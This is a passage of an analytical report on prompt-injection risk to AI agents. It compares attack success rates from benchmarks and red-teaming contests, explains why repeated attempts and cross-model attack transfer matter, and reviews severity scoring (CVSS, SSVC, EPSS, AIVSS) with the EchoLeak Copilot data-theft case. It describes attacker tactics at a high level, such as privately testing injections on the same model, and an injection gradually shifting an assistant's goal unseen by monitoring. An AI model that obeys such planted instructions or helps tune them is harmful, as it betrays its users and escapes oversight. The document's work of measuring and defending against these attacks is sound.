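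Much of the later evidence comes from a benchmark also called Indirect Prompt Injection, or IPI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced a benchmark built from the first competition, on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5:

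| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

The attack success rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 can be compared fairly, because both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. The drop is good evidence that Opus 5 resists known attacks better, but weaker evidence about attacks written specifically for Opus 5, for the reason CAISI's experiments showed. The gap between companies also calls for some caution, because Anthropic published the results and helped build the test. Anthropic also received the attacks that had worked on its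 own models in the second competition, to help train defences, but OpenAI and Meta were partners in that competition too and received the same kind of data.

Gray Swan opened an indirect-injection contest with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026, with new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a further challenge from 16 to 27 November, in which success rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That range is similar to the 0.5% to 8.5% of the earlier competition, but Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the similarity may not be meaningful. By December, the tracker also included results from version 2.0 of the IPI benchmark.

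### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). The chance passes 50% at 139 attempts.

"Independent" means that the result of one attempt gives no information about the next. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks work well and most don't work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. For Opus 4.5, that is about a hundred times the average attack success rate for that model.

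If one attack in 100 works half the time against an agent and the other 99 never work, the average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once depends on how they choose their attacks. An attacker who sends 100 different attacks, each picked at random, has the 39% chance calculated above. An attacker who picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 1% chance, because that attack is probably one that never works. An attacker who has already found the working attack has a 50% chance with the first email and a 94% chance within four.

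Participants in the competitions could also learn from earlier attempts, because they saw how the agent responded. They could revise their next attempt or try an attack that had worked on another model.

Benchmarks that report results at several attempt counts show how far from independent the attempts are. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for "very strong" attacks on that model at one, ten and 100 attempts. The table lists these figures with the IPI results and the results of CAISI's five-goal experiment, in which each attack was tried 25 times.

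| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
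| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The measured rate is lower than the independent rate in every row. This happens when cases differ in difficulty, because many of the extra attempts go to cases that have already been broken or never will be. In CAISI's experiment, if each attempt had had a 57% chance of breaking any given case, five attempts would have broken more than 98% of the cases. Since 25 attempts broke only 80%, some cases must have been almost immune.

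The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is therefore a poor way to predict a benchmark result from the success rate for a single attempt. It is also not a safe upper limit on a real attacker's success rate, because benchmarks like these reuse a stock of attacks, while a real attacker can improve between attempts. It is better to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts and report every result.

The realistic number of attempts depends on the system. Anyone can send an invoice agent a hundred emails. But an attacker who has to plant text in a document that the agent reads once a year gets one chance, so the single-attempt success rate is the relevant measure for that system.

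### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked together

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least six published success rates for indirect prompt injection or closely related attacks:

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the second competition | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
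| Ten strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
| A hundred strong attacks | 63% |

This model's highest attack success rate is 126 times its lowest. Using only accurate figures, a salesperson could make it look better or worse than nearly any rival by choosing which row to report for each model.

Comparing the two competitions is just as risky, because their scenarios, models, participants and definitions of success all differed. The reported success rate for indirect attacks was 27.1% in the first and 3.2% in the second, about a year later. The first competition's rate for all attacks is 3.4% when recalculated per message. These figures can't establish whether agents became eight times safer, as the reported rates suggest, or hardly changed, as the recalculated rate suggests.

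Attack success rate depends partly on who is attacking. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced their results. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because the work has become more technical. If the best attackers stopped taking part, success rates would fall even if the models stayed the same.

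Judging errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed half the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still report success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it tends to miss successful attacks on the first and count failed attacks as successes on the second. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

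AI companies' own reports don't use a common scale either. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found that the companies ran different tests and disclosed different information. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a benchmark from the first competition, an automated attack tool and its own browser tests, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services for GPT-5.5. An earlier VentureBeat comparison found that Google's document for Gemini 3 described improvements over previous models but gave no absolute attack success rates for each type of use.

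Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), who work for the AI security vendor Alice, tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios. They report in *ENT-IPI Bench* that every model failed in most of the scenarios. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Each company had an interest in its result, but the results don't contradict each other, because Alice's covers models doing general office work and Anthropic's covers a single model in its own software.

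Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a sound comparison of two systems' attack success rates. The two rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test has to measure its quantity accurately. In practice, this usually means testing both systems with the same goals, number of attempts and scoring. Whether they should also face the same attacks is less clear. Identical attacks make a test easy to repeat, but they favour whichever model the attacks weren't written for. Giving skilled attackers equal time on each model is closer to how a real attacker works, but it costs much more.

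### Reading a zero

Browser attacks on Opus 5 may still be possible despite its 0% result. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Even in the browser test, 129 independent trials with no successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, because a rate that high would still produce no successes one time in 20.

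Kaur measures how strongly a clean result, meaning no harm in any trial, supports a lower harm rate over a higher one. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, a clean result in 520 independent trials is nearly 14 times as probable under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as probable, which is hardly evidence. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials in the first case and about 4,600 in the second.

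As agents become safer, tests have to be larger to show it. Kaur's alternative is to use attackers whose results better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. These aren't necessarily the attackers with high success rates, since an attack that breaks every model 90% of the time doesn't help anyone choose between them. The first competition's finding that attackers broke every model in every scenario is strong evidence that the problem was universal in 2025, but it doesn't show which model to buy.

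### Why a low rate doesn't make a flaw minor

Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But most of those inputs are ordinary emails and web pages, and the rate applies only to attacks, so multiplying it by the total number of inputs would overstate how often the agent is hijacked.

An attack with a low success rate can still be profitable because attempts cost so little. If a forged invoice would bring in $50,000, an attack that works 0.5% of the time is worth $250 per email on average, and sending an email costs almost nothing. Even a much lower success rate would be profitable.

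If attackers know or can guess which model an agent runs on, they can often pay to use the same model, test attacks on it in private, and send the victim only one that worked. That attack's chance of success is then closer to the rerun rate of 50% than to the average of 0.5%. The attack may still work if they guess the wrong model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Since many companies build on the same few models, one good attack could work against many agents.

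The attack success rate also doesn't measure harm, and it reflects only part of how easy a flaw is to exploit. A flaw that makes an agent hand over a company's files one time in 200 is serious, and the agent's owner would be right to fix it before one that makes the agent send a stranger a harmless email half the time.

Still, a low rate is valuable when someone is monitoring for attacks. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who can't test attacks beforehand needs 200 attempts on average for each success. A company that notices the first few hostile emails and blocks the sender may stop the attacker before one works. If the company keeps no record of failed attacks, the attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

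## CVSS and other general severity schemes

An attack success rate doesn't measure harm, so a flaw's severity needs a separate score. The most widely used scoring system for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident response teams, owns CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. CVSS covers software and hardware in general, but vendors already use it to score flaws in agents, as Amazon did with Kiro Web.

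### The Base metrics

In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst starts scoring a flaw by judging eleven of its properties, called the Base metrics.

| Metric | Values, most severe first | What the analyst judges |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network (N), Adjacent (A), Local (L), Physical (P) | How close the attacker has to get |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low (L), High (H) | Whether the attacker has to get past built-in defences |
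| Attack Requirements (AT) | None (N), Present (P) | Whether the attack depends on how the system happens to be set up or running |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None (N), Low (L), High (H) | What access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User Interaction (UI) | None (N), Passive (P), Active (A) | Whether another person has to take part, and how knowingly |
| Vulnerable system: Confidentiality (VC), Integrity (VI), Availability (VA) | High (H), Low (L), None (N) | How much the system with the flaw leaks, how far an attacker can alter its data, and how badly its service suffers |
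| Subsequent systems: Confidentiality (SC), Integrity (SI), Availability (SA) | High (H), Low (L), None (N) | The same harms to any other system |

Analysts write their judgements as a string called a vector. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives the example of a flaw that reveals a computer's administrator password to an ordinary user, who can then log in as the administrator. The vector begins `AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N`, followed by ratings for the six kinds of harm in the same notation. The score is 8.5. The attacker needs a basic account on the machine (AV:L and PR:L) but no help from anyone else (UI:N). The attack does serious harm to that machine (VC, VI and VA are all High) and none to any other.

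Analysts assume that the attacker knows the system well and that the system has any configuration the attack needs. But they count only harm they are confident the attacker can achieve. If a web server reveals an administrator's password but there may be nowhere to enter it, FIRST counts only a loss of confidentiality. An analyst scoring the invoice agent would likewise need to know that the agent can make payments before counting a forged payment.

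Some CVSS metrics need interpretation when the flaw is in an agent. For Attack Vector, FIRST recommends Network if the vulnerable program receives the hostile data directly, and Local if a separate program receives the data and passes it on. An invoice agent that collects its own mail would get Network, while one that reads invoices an employee has saved to a folder would probably get Local, although the same invoice could work against both. However, another part of the guidance supports Network if the attack needs a network connection to succeed, for example to send out stolen data.

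Attack Complexity covers only defences, and FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts from it. Repeated attempts come under Attack Requirements, which is scored as Present when success depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control. An injection that works one time in fifty and one that works half the time both seem to score as Present, because the metric has only two values.

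User Interaction depends on how people use the agent. The value is None if the agent processes the inbox every night without being asked. It would be Passive if the agent reads invoices only when a manager asks, because Passive covers ordinary behaviour that happens to expose someone to an attack, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered. The value is Active if the attack works only when the manager dismisses a security warning.

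### The vulnerable system and subsequent systems

CVSS 3.1 had a single metric, Scope, for whether the harm spread beyond the component with the flaw. In version 4.0, analysts rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to subsequent systems, so they have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

FIRST treats a group of components as one system if the group has a coherent function and set of security policies. For example, a database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the speaker. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's private memory is part of the agent, while the bank's payment service is a subsequent system.

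The company's mailbox is harder to classify, and examples in the user guide support treating it either as part of the vulnerable system or as a subsequent system. FIRST says that SQL injection in a web application doesn't usually harm a subsequent system, because the application and its database share credentials and so have the same security scope. An agent with standing access to the whole mailbox resembles that application. In another example, a web application lets users edit only its own pages, but a flaw gives them access to the operating system's files. FIRST counts this as harm to a subsequent system. An agent limited to one mail folder resembles this second case if an attacker tricks it into opening the rest of the mailbox.

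In CVSS, FIRST also counts a flaw as a loss of integrity if it lets people deny what they did, for instance because the system kept no logs. An analyst could therefore use the existing metrics to record at least part of what OWASP calls Agent Untraceability.

An attack on an agent often combines two flaws, such as a prompt that an outsider can corrupt and a tool with too many permissions. Analysts normally score each flaw separately, but FIRST allows them to add a score for the chain. This score combines the ease of exploiting the flaw that lets the attacker in with the harm from the most damaging flaw. Two moderate flaws can produce a severe chain, and analysts should list the individual scores alongside the chain's score.

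### Threat, Environmental and Supplemental metrics

The Base score describes a reasonable worst case. The other three metric groups add information about current attacks, the customer's systems and the flaw's wider context.

The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity (E), with the values Attacked (A), Proof-of-Concept (P) and Unreported (U). A blank counts as Attacked, so filling it in can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. FIRST gave this metric more influence in version 4.0 because of concerns that many Base scores are too high.

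Customers use the Environmental metrics to fit a score to their own installation. A company can rate how much it needs the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (CR, IR and AR), and it can replace any Base value. For example, if its invoice agent can only draft payments, it could lower the integrity impact on the payment service. It can also raise values. If a flaw could predictably cause major injuries or deaths, as it might in an agent that controls machinery, the company can set the integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems to Safety, which ranks above High.

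The six Supplemental metrics never change the score:

- Safety (S) records whether the flaw could injure people.
- Automatable (AU) records whether an attacker could automate the attack across many targets.
- Recovery (R) records whether the system recovers by itself, needs a person's help or can't recover.
- Value Density (V) records how much an attacker gains from one success. A mail server is worth more than one person's email program.
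- Vulnerability Response Effort (RE) records how hard it is for customers to respond.
- Provider Urgency (U) is the supplier's own rating, from Clear to Red.

FIRST wants publishers to label each score with the metric groups it includes. CVSS-B uses only Base metrics, CVSS-BT uses Base and Threat, CVSS-BE uses Base and Environmental, and CVSS-BTE uses all three. Vendors and public databases usually publish only CVSS-B because they don't know each customer's circumstances.

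Other organisations may add their own metric groups to CVSS, but they must leave the existing definitions and formulas unchanged and keep the resulting score between 0 and 10. FIRST advises on such extensions but doesn't officially approve them, so AIVSS, which is built on CVSS, can't claim its approval.

### How a vector becomes a number

The metrics that affect the score can combine in about 15 million ways, but there are only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. The working group behind CVSS therefore sorted the combinations into sets of roughly similar severity. It used three levels for how easily an attacker can reach the system, two for the obstacles in the way, five for the harm to the vulnerable system and how much that harm matters, three for the harm to other systems, and three for exploit maturity. This gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets.

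Experts then judged which of two sets was more severe, one pair at a time. The group used their answers to rank the sets with Elo, a method that rates chess players by their results against each other. A bigger gap in Elo points between two sets means that an expert is more likely to call the higher-rated set more severe.

Next, the group divided the ranking into the same bands that version 3 had used. A flaw is Critical if it scores at least 9.0, High if it scores at least 7.0 but less than 9.0, and Medium if it scores at least 4.0 but less than 7.0. Any lower score is Low, except that a score of zero is labelled None.

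Five of the group's more than 30 members proposed boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the group averaged them. An algorithm then assigned scores within each band, giving sets with similar Elo points the same score.

The most severe vector in a set gets the set's full score, and the others get slightly less, depending on how far below it they are. FIRST gives the example of a database flaw with a Base score of 5.1. If the database's network can't be reached from the internet, the customer can change Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent. The flaw stays in the same set, so its score drops only to 4.9.

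A CVSS score is therefore a summary of expert opinion about which flaws are worse than others, not an estimate of losses from real attacks. A flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4. Base scores also use only part of the ranking, because a vector with blank Threat and Environmental metrics can fall into only 36 of the 270 sets. Five people drew the boundary between High and Critical, so a company that fixes Critical flaws in a day but allows a month for High ones is relying heavily on their judgment.

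The version matters too. Amazon's score for the Kiro Web flaw was 1.3 points lower under version 4.0 than under version 3.1.

### Severity and risk

FIRST states that Base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". These scores leave out the threat and the customer's own systems. The user guide describes a full CVSS-BTE score as much closer to risk, but even that score omits factors such as the number of customers affected, the financial cost of a breach and the company's legal duties.

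The difference can be very large for shared components, including many of the frameworks for building agents. An analyst scoring a flaw in a software library has to assume the worst plausible use of the library, such as in a program that runs with high privileges and accepts data from untrusted sources. FIRST then recommends scoring the flaw again for each product that uses the library. If a product never runs the faulty code, its score is 0, even if the library's score is high.

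### What SSVC, EPSS and the exploited list answer

Three other public systems answer questions that a CVSS Base score doesn't.

| System | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS Base score | How severe is this flaw? | A number from 0 to 10 |
| SSVC | What should we do about it? | A recommended action |
| EPSS | How likely is someone to exploit it in the next 30 days? | A probability |
| CISA's exploited list | Has someone already exploited it? | Listed or not listed |

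Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing how urgently to fix a flaw. In the version made by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the choice depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. It also depends on how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and to public well-being. The result is one of four actions. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means fixing it sooner than usual, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leadership.

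The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, uses machine learning to estimate each day how likely a software flaw is to be exploited. The estimate is based on the flaw's age and description, the vendor, online mentions and any public attack code. It does not account for how much harm an attack would do or what defences a particular customer has.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue records flaws that attackers have used. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because some attacks go undetected.

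### How far four systems disagree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on the same 600 vulnerabilities, which Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security updates from April to July 2024. The systems were CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and the Exploitability Index, a research tool that predicts exploitation from a vulnerability's description and the product's history. (Microsoft has a separate index of the same name.) The researchers used Microsoft's own CVSS scores and worked out the SSVC results themselves, once each for organisations with low, medium and high stakes. EPSS had scored only 458 of the vulnerabilities.

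The four systems hardly agreed. Koscinski and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found values between −0.01 and 0.03 across different systems. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems.

The kappa values exaggerate the disagreement because the researchers calculated them by cutting each scale into equal ranges. CVSS scores are mostly high and EPSS probabilities are mostly very low, so the two would fall in different ranges even if they ranked the flaws identically. When the researchers compared the rankings, they found weak to moderate agreement among CVSS, EPSS and the Exploitability Index. Some disagreement is also expected because the systems measure different things, and a flaw can be very severe but unlikely to attract attackers.

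The workload results are more worrying for a security team. CVSS had so many ties that a team asking for its top 20 vulnerabilities would get 198. More than half of the 600 scored 7 or higher. The top three ranges that EPSS used contained only four vulnerabilities, so a team could manage that number but would miss nearly all the rest.

Thirteen of the 600 flaws were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600, so this is only modest evidence that CVSS identifies the flaws attackers will use. Nine of the 13 had an EPSS probability below 10%, one had a probability between 70% and 80%, and the other three had no EPSS score. SSVC can't be tested fairly against the list, because the researchers used the list to decide which flaws counted as exploited in SSVC.

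In a larger test, Koscinski and colleagues looked up the earlier EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then on CISA's list. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score at all. The researchers conclude that EPSS is unreliable when used alone. That is reasonable advice for anyone who planned to wait for a high probability before acting, but the test doesn't show that the forecasts are inaccurate. If EPSS accurately gives 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each, about 50 should be exploited even though none scored near 50%. Checking the forecasts would also require counting the flaws that nobody exploited.

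The study advises against averaging scores from different scoring systems, and suggests that organisations interpret each score according to how important the affected system is to them. This advice probably holds for agents too, but the study is only indirect evidence about them because its sample came from Microsoft products, such as Windows and Office, in 2024.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

Two organisations can also score the same flaw differently with the same system. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let attackers steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a company's documents and messages. The CVE record, as copied by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), contains two CVSS 3.1 Base scores, one from Microsoft and one from NIST's US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both vectors begin `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`, and the table shows how each one ends.

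| Scored by | Rest of the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N` | 9.3, Critical |
| NVD | `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` | 7.5, High |

Microsoft and the NVD agree that the attack was easy to carry out over a network, without an account or help from a user. They also agree that the loss of confidentiality was high and that the service stayed available. They disagree about Scope (S), which Microsoft rated Changed and the NVD Unchanged, and about Integrity (I), which Microsoft rated Low and the NVD None. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing only Scope to Microsoft's rating would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only Integrity would raise it to 8.2.

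The record doesn't give either organisation's reasons. The Scope rating depends on whether the exposed data belonged to Copilot or to other systems. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), attackers could have taken chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. SharePoint is a separate product with its own access rules, which supports Microsoft's rating. But Copilot was allowed to read those files, so the case also resembles a web application and its database, which supports the NVD's rating.

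The disagreement about Integrity may be over whether hijacking an assistant is itself damage. The official description mentions only information disclosure, which fits the NVD's rating of None. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's actions as a small loss of integrity, even if no stored file changed. The same question would come up for almost any agent that an attacker tricks into leaking data.

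Under version 4.0, an analyst would have to record whether the data came from the vulnerable system (VC), a subsequent system (SC) or both. This would make the answers to both questions easier to see, though it wouldn't settle either one. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the version 4.0 severity as pending in its entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Microsoft's full vector also includes the judgements that no working attack code was known, that an official fix existed, and that the flaw was confirmed. These don't count towards the Base score, but including them lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.1, so the flaw is Critical or High depending on which of Microsoft's two scores a customer reads.

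CISA's SSVC entries for EchoLeak changed as well. CISA first rated the technical impact as partial and three days later as total, according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). SSVC allows only these two values for technical impact. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack but that nobody had exploited it.

The oddest figure is from EPSS, which on 16 November 2026 gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of being exploited within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of the flaws it scores. But Microsoft had fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, before it published the CVE record, and customers didn't have to do anything. The forecast may reflect the amount written about EchoLeak, since EPSS uses online mentions as an input. For a hosted agent that the vendor has already fixed, none of these figures can help a customer decide what to patch, though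 the severity score is still useful for judging how serious the exposure was while it lasted.

### Who assigns CVE numbers and scores

The CVE Program authorises companies and other bodies to assign CVE numbers, usually for flaws in their own products. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's number, wrote its description and gave it the score of 9.3. The NVD then copies each new record. Its staff have traditionally "enriched" records, which NIST describes as adding CVSS scores, CWE weakness types and data on the affected products. Since July 2024, according to the update log on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, the NVD has also displayed CISA's scores, so one flaw can have scores from three organisations.

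This system is short of staff time. NIST (2026) reports that submissions of new CVEs rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same months of 2025. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

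On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record. It now prioritizes flaws that could have widespread effects, including those on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. It still lists the rest, but labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. It also moved the backlog of records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. If whoever assigned the CVE number has already provided a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. Users can email NIST to request a score or enrichment.

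NIST's announcement doesn't mention AI, but the change probably leaves many AI components without a NIST score. Developers often build agents from small open-source frameworks, plugins and tool servers. Few of these are likely to meet NIST's criteria, which are designed for software whose failure would cause widespread harm. A flaw in one could still be very serious for a company whose agent relies on it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

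The scores a customer can find now depend mainly on who assigned the CVE number. If the assigner provided a score, that may be the only one. If EchoLeak had appeared in late 2026, the public record might have contained only Microsoft's 9.3. Vendors have a reason to give their own flaws low scores, although Microsoft's was the higher of the two scores EchoLeak actually received. If the assigner didn't provide a score and the flaw isn't a priority for NIST, there may be no score unless CISA adds one. Misbehaviour by a model may not even have a CVE number.

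A missing score can be mistaken for a low one. If a company's software sorts flaws by NVD score, an unscored flaw in its agent framework may end up at the bottom of the list or disappear from it. The company can calculate a score itself on the NVD's website, but it needs to know enough about the flaw to choose a value for each metric. EchoLeak's official description is one sentence long, and Microsoft and the NVD chose different values for two of the eight metrics.

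## AIVSS, a severity score for agents

CVSS has no metric for how independently an agent acts, what it remembers between sessions or whether it can rewrite its own instructions. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) accounts for properties like these by adding an agentic uplift, which OWASP's documents call AARS, to a flaw's CVSS score.

Version 0.8 appears to be the latest. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced it on 19 March 2026, and Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, still described it as current that July. Huang is one of the project's five leaders and was lead author of the red-teaming guide that has no severity scale of its own.

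OWASP explains the idea with an SQL injection flaw that has a CVSS score of 8.0. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone. OWASP calls the agent's capabilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws.

### The ten factors

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds up the results.

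| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Answers questions in ordinary language but doesn't act on them | Plans and uses tools on the basis of ordinary language |
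| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Bases decisions on broad signals from its environment |
| Non-determinism | Always does the same thing with the same input | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Logs make every step traceable | Logs are partial or fragmented | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers only the current session | Keeps long-term memory across sessions |
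| Identity | Uses one fixed account | Changes roles in limited ways, such as for a particular tool | Takes on other roles, or crosses between customers' accounts, as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Can't change its configuration | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

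An assessor might give the invoice agent 1 each for autonomy, language and persistence, because it pays without approval, follows ordinary written requests and keeps notes from earlier sessions. If it has one fixed account and can't change its own configuration, it gets 0 for identity and self-modification. With 0.5 for each of the other five factors, its sum is 5.5.

All ten factors count equally, so keeping notes from last month adds as much to the score as moving money without approval. OWASP also lists the factors that matter most for each of its ten core risks, but the formula doesn't use this list. For tool misuse, the listed factors are autonomy, tools and language.

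It's unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. The table describes the agent, but OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability. Its worked examples also often score a factor by its relevance to the attack. In one, an assistant gets 0 for tools because no tool access is "relevant to this low-impact information provision scenario". An assessor scoring the assistant itself would first have to find out which tools it has. Two careful assessors could get different sums for the same flaw in the same agent.

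Non-determinism is the factor closest to attack success rate, but it measures whether an agent's behavior varies, not how often an attack succeeds. An agent that obeys planted text one time in 50 and one that obeys it half the time could both get 1, because both vary. An agent that obeys it every time could get 0, because its response to planted text is predictable.

### From the factors to a score

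AIVSS combines the factor sum with the CVSS score in two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first step adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10 to the CVSS score. A factor sum of 10 adds nearly all of the gap, and a sum of 0 adds none. The second step lowers the total if the agent has good protections. The assessor then rounds the result to one decimal place and rates it using the CVSS severity bands, so 7.0 is High and 9.0 is Critical.

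| Input | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 (default) | Working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
| Threat multiplier | 0.50 | The flaw is theoretical, with no known exploit |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Protections are missing or ineffective |
| Mitigation factor | 0.83 | Protections are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks |
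| Mitigation factor | 0.67 | Protections are effective, tested and consistently enforced in real conditions |

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier almost as high as the value for active attacks because it sees a negligible difference between a demonstrated exploit and a real attack on an agent. It argues that many exploits against agents are ordinary sentences, so an attacker has nothing to compile, and that attackers can use their own agents to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit.

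The first reason applies much better to prompt injection than to a tampered software library, which AIVSS also covers. Even for prompt injection, a published attack may rarely work on a newer model, as CAISI found when it tried existing attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The default mitigation factor gives no credit for protections, because OWASP considers those for agents often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. An assessor who wants a lower value has to show that the protections work. A penetration test could provide that evidence, but OWASP doesn't specify how many attacks the protections have to withstand.

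The mitigation factor never goes below 0.67, so protections can cut a score by at most a third. OWASP set this limit because agents behave unpredictably, so even tested protections can't cover everything they might do.

### Two examples, line by line

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks. The goal-manipulation example has the lowest CVSS score, and the tool-misuse example ties for the highest.

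In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant starts giving inaccurate results, and the monitoring doesn't detect this. OWASP rates the attack as difficult and the harm as low, which gives a CVSS score of 2.1.

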